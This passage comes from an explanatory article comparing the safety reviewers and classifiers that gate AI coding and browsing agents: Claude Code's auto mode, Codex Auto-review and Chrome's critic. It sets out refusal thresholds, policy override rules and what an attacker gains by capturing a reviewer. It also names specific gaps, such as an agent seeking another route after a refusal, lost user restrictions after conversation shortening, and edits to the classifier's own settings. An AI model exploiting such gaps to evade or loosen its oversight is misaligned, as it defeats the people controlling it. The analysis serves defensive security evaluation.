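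Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex's limits are 3 in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews, and both apply to a single turn, meaning the work an agent does in response to one message. In a long session, an agent refused once in every ten reviews would reach Claude Code's limit after 200 reviews but would never reach Codex's. False alarms alone would produce 20 refusals in Claude Code after about 5,000 reviewed actions, on average.

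What happens at the limit may matter more than the number. Codex ends the turn, which stops the agent's work. Claude Code goes back to asking the user and resumes auto mode once the user approves an action. The user therefore makes the final decision, although people did much worse than the classifier in Anthropic's own experiment. Three refusals in a row are unusual, so the user may pay closer attention, but nobody has published a test of that.

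When no person was present to ask, the first version of Claude Code's auto mode ended the run at the limit. In the same situation, the current version blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working. This makes it harder for an attacker to stop an agent by provoking false alarms, but it also gives a misled agent more time to find another way to do what was refused.

When the critic rejects a step, Chrome's planner receives feedback and revises its plan. It can return control to the user after repeated failures, but Parker doesn't say how many. Google also doesn't say in its posts whether an action runs if the critic is unavailable, which would be worth knowing before a company let the agent use important accounts.

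### Who may change the rules

Users and administrators can both edit auto mode's policy, and Claude Code combines their entries. An organisation might configure the classifier to block changes to a database, but a developer can add an exception that overrides the block. Anthropic says the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". Organisations that want a firm limit can write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

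The policy also contains prohibitions that neither a developer's exceptions nor a user's request can override, including one on sending private data to outsiders. But a user who replaces the list without including the defaults removes this prohibition too. Recent versions also let users replace the reviewer itself by choosing which model acts as the classifier.

The user's messages also affect what the classifier blocks. A user can clear a block on force-pushing by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo". If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if this removes the user's message, the restriction can be lost.

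Codex gives an organisation firmer control. The organisation's policy takes precedence over a user's own, and administrators can limit which reviewers employees may choose. OpenAI publishes the default policy. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again, so a careless approval isn't always enough to let a dangerous action through.

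Claude Code's agent needs the classifier's approval to edit the settings folder, which can contain the classifier's own rules. A captured classifier could therefore approve a lasting change that loosens those rules. Claude Code has a restricted mode in which the classifier can't approve such edits. An organisation can also set its rules centrally, where a developer's agent can't remove them.

### What an attacker would gain

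Suppose the shop's deployment agent runs on Claude Code without a sandbox. If an attacker captured the classifier, it would approve any command the agent proposed. The command would run with the developer's access, which might include the live website and the shop's cloud accounts. The only remaining safeguards would be the deny rules, the prompts that users have required and the special treatment of destructive deletions. This reviewer would be the most valuable of the three to capture.

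A sandbox can limit what an attacker gains by capturing the classifier. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, and when a command needs to reach a website, the classifier can approve that website for that command only. A captured classifier could still approve a harmful connection, but it would have to do so again for each command.

Codex's Auto-review works only alongside a sandbox, so an attacker who captured the reviewer would gain the actions that the sandbox blocks, such as sending files to an outside server. The reviewer can also read tool output and files, so it may see secrets that Claude Code's classifier never receives.

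Codex and Claude Code also differ in how they explain a refusal to the agent. Codex returns the reviewer's reasons, so a captured reviewer could use them to give harmful advice. In most sessions, Claude Code returns only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", so a captured classifier has little ability to instruct the agent.

An attacker would gain the least from capturing Chrome's critic alone. The critic's approval adds no permissions, so the browsing agent would be about as exposed as it would be without a critic. Chrome would still restrict the agent to relevant websites and require the user's confirmation before it opened certain banking or medical sites. The agent also has no direct access to saved passwords. The variant that approves new websites is a better target, because an attacker who controlled it could let the agent reach other sites where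 the user is logged in.

These judgements assume that the attacker controls the reviewer but not the agent. But in each product, one company usually supplies both models, and Claude Code increasingly runs the review on the same server as the agent's model. An attacker who took over such a server could make the agent propose a harmful action and the reviewer approve it, for many customers at once. This would give the attacker nearly the power of a captured modifier. Breaking into a major AI company's servers is presumably very hard, but a customer can't reduce that risk by improving the reviewer's instructions.

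### Security boundaries or aids

A security boundary is a limit that should hold even when someone attacks it, so a vendor treats any way to bypass it as a flaw to fix. An aid makes harm less likely but will sometimes fail.

Anthropic and OpenAI both present their reviewers as aids. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview. Auto mode is now the default, but Anthropic's documentation still warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

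OpenAI's own precautions match that description. In its settings for employees, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in a sandbox and blocks network destinations it doesn't want Codex to reach. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate identities for agents and records of what they do. Of these measures, OpenAI treats the sandbox as the boundary. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes it as enforcing the file and network limits that the user controls.

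Google's language is stronger. Parker calls the critic a "high-trust system component", but also describes it as an extra layer of defence. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, tells business customers that if an attack tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". Without a published error rate, customers can't judge how often that is true. Isolating the critic from web pages helps by limiting what can influence it, but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

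The descriptions of human approval also differ. In December 2025, Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. In August 2026, Berschadski described Chrome as requiring explicit approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have strengthened the check between those dates, or the second description may be less careful. The difference matters because an attacker can mislead a model into continuing when it should pause, but can't do that to a fixed rule in the browser.

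Google also pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating breaches of the agent's security boundaries, which is Parker's term for the limits on which websites the agent may reach. A single wrong approval by the critic might not qualify for payment if those limits still held.
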